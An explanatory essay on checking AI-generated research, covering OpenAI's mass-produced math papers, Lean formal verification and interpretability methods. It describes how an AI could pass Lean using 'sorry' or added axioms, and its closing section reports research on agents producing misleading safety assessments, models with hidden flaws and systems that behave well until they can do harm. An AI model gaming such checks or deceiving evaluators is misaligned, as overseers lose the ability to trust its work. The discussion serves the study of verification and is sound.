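OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model made progress on 372 of them, or about one in eleven. Most of the results came from a single prompt, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) convert this very roughly to between $100 and $1,000. They also report that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases.

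A correct proof is correct whether it took one attempt or 4,000. In statistics, one success in eleven attempts would be worrying, because some tests of effects that don't exist succeed by luck. When OpenAI published ten earlier results that summer, the programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had failed to solve. Readers need that number to judge the model, but they can judge the ten proofs without it.

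Somebody still has to find out which proofs are correct. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who runs the Xena blog, notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that none of the three came with Lean code. Leech and colleagues count 14 other papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics. OpenAI had warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

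Other papers in the release also depend on one another. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, and it uses new results from two others. If each of three such papers independently had a 95 per cent chance of being right, there would be only an 86 per cent chance that the whole argument was sound.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can write both mathematical statements and their proofs. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013, while he was at Microsoft. This short example adapts one from slides by de Moura:

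```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, 2 * k + 1 = n
theorem odd_squared (n : Nat) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) :=
  fun ⟨k, h⟩ => ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [← h]; ring⟩
```

The first line defines an odd number as one that equals 2k + 1 for some whole number k. The second states the theorem, that if n is odd then n × n is odd too. The third is the proof. It takes the k that makes n odd, offers 2k² + 2k as the number that makes n × n odd, and calls a small program named `ring` to confirm the algebra:

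(2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

If somebody changed the last 2 in the proof to a 3, the two sides would no longer match and Lean would report an error. It would also catch a sign error in the algebra.

In the proof assistant Lean, programs like `ring` write parts of a proof, and a language model can write the rest. Nobody has to trust either, because Lean breaks their output into elementary logical steps and a small program called the kernel checks each one. People can also export a proof and check it with a different program. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this lets mathematicians who have never met build on one another's work.

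Presentation swayed the AI reviewers in *BadScientist*, but a proof assistant's kernel checks only the formal steps of a proof, so neither presentation nor the author's reputation can affect the result.

A checker this strict also changes the arithmetic of base rates. When only one hypothesis in a hundred was true, a positive result from an ordinary statistical test had a 0.14 chance of being right. Suppose that one attempted proof in a hundred is correct, that 80 per cent of the correct ones pass, and that Lean wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million. The chance that an accepted proof is correct is then

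(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.000001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.9999.

The one in a million is a guess, but the answer would still be about 0.99 if the true figure were a hundred times worse. Large numbers of bad proofs therefore waste computing time but hardly lower the value of the proofs that pass.

Until recently, few mathematicians had the time to put their proofs into a form that a computer could check. Thomas Hales spent years doing this for his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that the work took about 20 person-years. In September 2026 an Anthropic model wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Buzzard, who had been working on one himself, acknowledged in *FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it* (2026) that the company had finished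 first. His computer ran out of memory when he tried to check Anthropic's code, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Shorter proofs need much less computing power. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify a paper.

An AI system may get code past Lean by using a loophole instead of a proof. If the word `sorry` replaces a step, Lean accepts the step without proof, along with everything built on it. An author can also add a convenient assumption as an axiom. Software can search for both. The Italian company noze ran such a search on OpenAI's ten earlier results and reports in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that the main files contained neither. A bug in Lean's kernel would be harder to spot. Lean has had at least one that could have let it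 accept a false statement, which is a good reason to run important proofs through a second checker written by different people.

### Proving a different theorem

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code. Somebody still has to compare that statement with the theorem in the paper.

By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If somebody accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true simply because no number meets both conditions, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

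OpenAI's release has 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194 announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code instead proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls "already an impressive achievement". A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

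OpenAI never said the code always covered a paper's main theorem, and Buzzard suspects OpenAI published some formalizations before they were finished. But a reader who knows only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume Lean has confirmed its main theorem. By mid-November nobody had systematically compared the formal statements in the release with the papers, although Buzzard had no reason to expect the rest to fail.

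Some of these comparisons are easy. One of OpenAI's results shows that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study the spacing of prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked. But when Mathlib lacks a definition, someone has to write it. A draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code, not including a proof.

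The classification of finite simple groups is harder still. It lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones that fit no general pattern. The company Axiom has produced a complete Lean proof, which is 43.1 million lines long according to *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues. The definitions behind the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the exceptional groups, and he thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

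That is decent evidence against one kind of mistake. If the code defined an exceptional group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a definition loose enough to include extra groups would make the theorem weaker, and the proof would still work.

In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but warn that a badly run one would probably do "lasting damage". For example, mathematicians might prove thousands of further theorems from a faulty definition, all of them correct but about the wrong object. Polywater theorists similarly calculated the properties of structures that had nothing to do with the liquid in the tubes.

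### Correct papers that nobody understands

The Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, getting even slightly closer to the best answer than standard methods do is as hard as solving the problem exactly. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards a proof. OpenAI's release included one, with Lean code. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the messages that Moshkovitz, his wife, sent him that night. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", with irrelevant citations and a bizarre new construction at its centre.

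Lippincott's polywater paper convinced many chemists of something false. In this case a machine had checked the result, but an expert in the field could hardly read the paper. Good writing is therefore an unreliable sign of correctness, and in mathematics readers no longer need to rely on it, because a machine can check the proof.

The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Other mathematicians can still use the theorems straight away, because their truth doesn't depend on anyone understanding the proofs. But a proof usually contains ideas that work on other problems, and people can't reuse an idea they don't understand. Aaronson thinks experts who absorbed the new ideas could do a great deal with them, though he adds that people could also leave that job to AI. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences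 on understanding such results.

Formal checking can also correct human work. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification, which fills thousands of journal pages. While translating the proof, Axiom's team found an issue in a published argument for one of its main steps, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and had to use a different argument.

Lean can check whether a result is correct, but not whether a paper gives proper credit. In August 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints that OpenAI had not followed academic norms in its earlier results. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and would make small updates to the paper, although the complaints were about its conduct.

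### Hard to find, quick to check

Some answers can be checked without a proof assistant. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that 83 times 97 equals 8,051 takes a few seconds.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, turned out to have an answer of this kind. It concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another by addition and multiplication alone. For example, the map

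(x, y) → (x + y², y)

has the inverse (u, v) → (u − v², v), which takes every point back to where it started. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point, and for this map it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse of the same kind.

Over the decades, mathematicians produced many attempted proofs of the Jacobian conjecture with subtle errors that took other experts to find. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check such a counterexample, somebody confirms that a three-by-three determinant is constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, which means it has no inverse. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian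 conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

That same month, an attack published by Anthropic persuaded the designers of HAWK, a digital signature scheme, to withdraw it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026). A digital signature shows that a message really comes from its supposed sender, and HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review, though nobody had deployed it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July, describes the attack, which Claude Mythos Preview found while working with one researcher. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, so a key that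 should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Derjaguin took at least three years to give up polywater after he learned of the impurities in his samples. HAWK's designers had an easier decision, though they may also have been more open-minded. Both the scheme and the attack were public sets of instructions, so the designers could compare them without visiting a laboratory or arguing about whose samples were clean. They had also entered HAWK in a competition in which other cryptographers are supposed to look for weaknesses. But when people can't run an attack in full, they have to check an estimate of how long it would take.

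Both checks can refute a claim but not establish it. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture and a single attack can break a signature scheme, but two years of failed attacks had not shown that HAWK was secure. Counterexamples are also fairly uncommon. Leech and colleagues count 78 among OpenAI's 372 results, and most of the others are general proofs that somebody has to read or formalize.

### What experiments can borrow

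The proof checker Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but in an experimental science some of those assumptions are measurements. Lean could check the calculation of how many neutrons cold fusion should have emitted, but not whether a cell in Utah had produced the watt of heat that the calculation assumes.

The closest equivalent for a data analysis is rerunning the code. AI agents already do this well, but a successful rerun doesn't show whether the data came from a contaminated sample.

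Researchers can also register a prediction by depositing their hypothesis, the outcome they will measure and their planned analysis in a dated public registry before they collect any data. If they later report a different measure, anyone can see the change. This removes most of the freedom to run a hundred analyses and publish the best one.

In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied whether registration affected the results of large, publicly funded US trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when investigators had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same years, including the standard of care that new treatments had to beat, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

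A registered prediction can come true for the wrong reason. Barnes could have registered all his voltage peaks in advance and then counted flashes at every one, because he knew the dial setting. If the data already exist, an AI agent can run the analysis first and register the prediction afterwards. It can also register a thousand predictions and report only the ones that come true by luck. Registration therefore works best when the data don't exist yet and someone also counts the failures.

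Blind prediction contests deal with both problems. The best known is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has tested predictions of protein structures every two years since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published, or are about to measure. They give entrants only the amino acid sequences, and assessors then compare the predicted shapes with the measured ones.

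The main score is

(P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström of their measured positions once the two shapes are lined up, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 70, 90, 98 and 100 per cent would score 89.5. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, had a median score of 92.4, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. The entrants couldn't fit their predictions to answers they had not seen, and the organisers scored every group on the same set of targets. Biologists therefore accepted very quickly that the system worked, even though nobody could fully explain how it reached its predictions.

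A high median does not prove that the next prediction is right. AlphaFold 2 did worse on some targets than on others, and the contest provides little evidence about its accuracy on proteins unlike those tested, such as ones that never settle into a single shape. The measured structures can also contain errors, and a protein packed in a crystal may be shaped slightly differently than it is in a living cell.

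The contest also needs a steady supply of unpublished answers. Structural biologists provide them at little extra cost because they are determining protein structures anyway. For most new alloys or drug targets, no such answers exist, so somebody would have to pay for the measurements before a contest could begin.

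## Interpretability and alignment research as a hard case

Interpretability researchers examine the calculations inside a neural network to try to explain how it produces its outputs. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, hope to use these explanations to detect a system that behaves well in tests for the wrong reasons.

CASP can check predictions against protein structures measured in a laboratory, but interpretability and alignment research have no independent record of what a network is computing. Researchers can, however, copy a network exactly, change any part of it and run it again, an advantage Wood did not have in Nancy. The best corrections in interpretability have used this ability to do what Wood did with the prism, removing the supposed cause of an explanation and checking whether the explanation changed.

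### Saliency maps and random weights

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Whatever the network has learned is in those weights, so an explanation of what it learned should no longer fit the network if someone replaces them with random numbers.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this on pictures that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. Their simplest example is the function

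f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where the explanation is just the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), since these show how strongly the output responds to each input. If the weights change, the explanation has to change too. The researchers randomised the weights of real image networks, both cumulatively, layer by layer, and one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test they trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a photograph of a bird might carry the label "truck".

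Some maps barely changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of these methods, reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM depended on neither the weights nor the training data. A map that traces the outline of a bird can still seem to show that the network detected the bird, but a simple edge-finding filter would trace the same outline without any training.

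Two replies appeared in 2021. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* argued that the test's outcome depended on the images. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object. The researchers therefore made pictures containing a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps now highlighted the object that determined the answer and looked different from a random network's maps. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* compared eight methods and found that every method that leaves the network's gradients (its measured sensitivities to each input) unmodified responded to randomisation.

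The first reply is a good criticism of the 2018 design, so a method that fails the original test isn't necessarily useless. But someone looking at the map of an ordinary photograph still can't tell whether a random network would have produced the same map. Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because nobody knows what the correct map is, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks* concedes.

### Readable features in networks that know nothing

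Language models raised the same problem on a larger scale. At each layer, a model represents a piece of text as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a few entries in a much larger dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a latent, stands for one concept. There are too many latents for people to read, so a language model describes each one from examples of text that activate it. A model then uses the description to judge which highlighted words actually activated the latent. Good descriptions score close to 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

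In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random numbers every time a word appeared, so there was nothing consistent to find. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored them with automated interpretability metrics. In the largest model, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control scored close to chance.

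The control helps explain the result because a random network still turns the word "Paris" into the same meaningless numbers each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a clear "Paris" latent even though the network has learned nothing about France. The latent reflects a real regularity, but one that comes from the text rather than the network.

Heap and colleagues also report evidence in the method's favour. The random copies of small models scored noticeably worse than the trained ones, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference in one-layer models and in models trained on chess. Heap's group also found that latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represent more abstract ideas, while those in random models mostly responded to one word or a few. The paper's new title is fairer than the original, *Sparse Autoencoders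 Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, because the failure was mainly in the scores that people used to judge the autoencoders.

### A dead fish in a scanner

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many spots without correcting for chance findings, which was common practice at the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent for language models. The researchers randomised all the weights of BERT, an early language model, gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for patterns of activity that correlated with positive or negative reviews. Several patterns were statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and a simple classifier trained on the activity could predict the sentiment to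 some extent.

A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the first result. The second is harder to remove, because a random network passes on some information about its input words, and a classifier can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. The classifier's success shows that the information is present, but people often report it as evidence that the network uses that information.

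The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. If the real network were no different from 20 randomised ones, it would score higher than all of them only one time in 21, or just under 5 per cent. Most of these comparisons need no retraining, so they take little compute even for large models.

Deletion tests and comparisons with random networks can't catch every mistake. Networks often contain several pathways that could each produce the same behaviour, so a researcher may delete the component responsible and see no change because another takes over. Wood's test of N-rays didn't have this problem, because the apparatus had no second prism to replace the one he removed. Several incompatible explanations may also fit the same network equally well, and showing that each fits it better than a random network doesn't establish which is right.

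One objection is that these are faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. The paper replies that many of the fixes so far have been statistical controls, added case by case. That is true, but the objection has some merit, because Heap's group could tell trained networks from random ones once they measured something more suitable.

### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron is a unit in a network that combines many incoming numbers into one, its activation. In the image network InceptionV1, for example, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

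The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. An n-dimensional space can fit only n directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly so. If only a few concepts are active at once, they interfere with one another only slightly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, explains that the number of neurons needed depends on how the concepts are read back. With the simplest method, a single linear map, it grows almost with the square of the number of active concepts, while with a more elaborate search it can grow in proportion to that number.

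In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread it. He calls this a working hypothesis. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at the company Goodfire estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023 a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

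Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures have an ordinary explanation in how they developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version.

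The essay got a mixed reception. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, quotes one researcher calling the essay a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work.

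*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, soon provided more systematic evidence. It studied a model that sends each word to a few specialised sub-networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model using them was 95 per cent accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had shown that researchers could trace a model's computations using about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

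In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron added the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks like a clear mixture if judged only by what activates it, a password-cracking program and a book of the Bible.

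### What the neuron counts leave open

Some of the disagreement is about what to count. If a neuron has one job when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, Cammarata's method counts two poles with one job each, while a supporter of superposition could count one mixed neuron. Counting by pole is defensible, because the two signs push the output in opposite directions and the rest of the network can respond to them differently. But if 90 per cent of poles had a single job and the poles were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have a single job at each pole.

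Shone and Dunlap's 1 per cent figure is also narrower than it seems, because it does not cover neurons that add unrelated concepts at different times but never together.

Whether a neuron's jobs are related is harder to pin down. Cammarata writes that when his team looks closely at a neuron's supposedly unrelated jobs, they almost always turn out to be related. For example, a neuron for the Titanic was often predicting the word "boat". He may be right, but rechecking only the unfavourable cases can bias a count, as it did in Benveniste's laboratory, so the neurons that already seem to have one job need the same check.

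The Goodfire accuracy figure comes from an easy comparison, because random text seldom resembles the text that activates a given neuron. A harder test would be to use the description of a "Colorado" neuron to distinguish passages about Colorado from passages about Utah.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or part of a word, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This doesn't show that any of those neurons mixes concepts. It does mean that an explanation of one step could have 286,000 parts, each perfectly clear, and still be impossible for a person to follow.

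An average can also hide the cases that matter most for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of test prompts matters. If one passage in a thousand accounted for the whole 2.9 per cent rise, and its error started at the same level as the others, the error on that passage would have gone up about thirtyfold.

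The two views may be partly compatible. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the shared channel through which a model's layers pass information, but not in the neurons, because the channel needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

A blind comparison could settle much of the remaining disagreement. Before seeing any data, both sides would agree on what counts as one job and how weak an activation to include. Raters would then judge a shuffled set of real neurons, random mixtures of neurons, and neurons from a network with random weights, without knowing which was which. If the real neurons scored 90 per cent and the random mixtures 80, Cammarata's figure would mean much less than it seems to. If the mixtures scored 20 per cent, the result would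 be strong evidence for his view. About 200 of each would usually be enough to detect even the ten-point difference. Goodfire has run comparisons with random directions, though its paper covers only one model, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of the 90 per cent claim.

The raters would also need a positive control, like the californium that physicists used to check the cold fusion gamma rays. Researchers could build small networks known to store unrelated concepts in the same neurons and include them in the set. A method that found only one concept per neuron in those networks too could not help decide the question.

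### Can AI agents do alignment research?

AI agents already do a good deal of the work in this field, including writing Goodfire's neuron descriptions. Some researchers want them to take over much more of it, so that alignment research can keep up as AI systems become more capable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines one such plan, in which developers would build agents that can write code, run experiments and design safety tests. After confirming that the agents are not secretly pursuing their own goals, the developers would hand over a growing share of the research to them.

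Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if every agent is honest. Many alignment tasks are hard to supervise, so the agents could produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments". John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a similar argument in January 2025. He worried less about early powerful systems sabotaging the research than about them producing plausible work that didn't solve the problem for their successors. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, also sees many ways to fail but thinks "we have a real shot". He expects experimental work to be easier to check than conceptual arguments, and hopes that automating the experimental work will help with the conceptual work.

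Optimists can point to modest results on tasks with known answers, where a wrong answer counts as wrong however well the agent writes it up. In July 2025 Anthropic described agents that investigated a model researchers had trained to have a hidden flaw. A single agent identified the flaw in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42 per cent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons, some of them chosen by a Claude agent, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours and steered models about as well as methods that need training. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

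Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a similar preference among human researchers in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team at Google DeepMind had shifted away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to problems where experiments could show whether they were making progress.

A measurable task can still have the wrong measure. Part 2 also examines "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers often judge it by whether the model gets worse at answering questions on topics such as hacking. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. An agent told to lower the test score could have invented any of these methods and truthfully reported success. However, further measurements, of the neurons themselves, helped to expose the problem.

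It is less clear whether evaluators can recognise bad work when there is no score. The experts in Kirgis's study had no trouble rejecting both AI-written papers, but they had already spent months on the same two questions. The evidence from interpretability is less encouraging. In many cases, the scores that Heap examined did not distinguish a trained network from a random one, and well-informed readers disagreed about whether Cammarata's essay was a breakthrough or a hunch. People wrote that essay and did most of the earlier work, so the difficulty doesn't come from AI.

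AI could make evaluation of research less reliable if developers train agents to win evaluators' approval. Suppose that one research result in ten is sound, and that evaluators approve 90 per cent of sound results and 10 per cent of unsound ones. Half of the approved results are then sound. If training teaches the agents to make unsound work more persuasive, so that evaluators approve half of it, the sound share drops to about 17 per cent. This can happen even if the evaluators are as careful as before and the agents don't intend it.

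The pessimists also assume that mistakes will be discovered too late. An error in making AI more capable eventually shows up in poor results or sales, and the company can try again. Alignment errors in today's chatbots often show up too, as ChatGPT's excessive flattery did. The pessimists worry about systems much more capable than their evaluators, which might behave well until they could do serious harm. Nobody has direct evidence about such systems, so neither side can claim that experience supports its view. The potential harm is a good reason to want stronger evidence for an alignment result than for a new alloy.

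Proof checkers can help only with the theorems in alignment research. For the rest, researchers could at least measure how good the evaluators are. They could plant subtle errors in alignment studies, as Litvak did in psychology papers, mix the flawed studies with sound ones, and give them all to the people who would have to approve an agent's work. A poor score would support Bowkis and Wentworth, but a good score would be harder to interpret because the test could include only flaws that somebody already knew how to plant.
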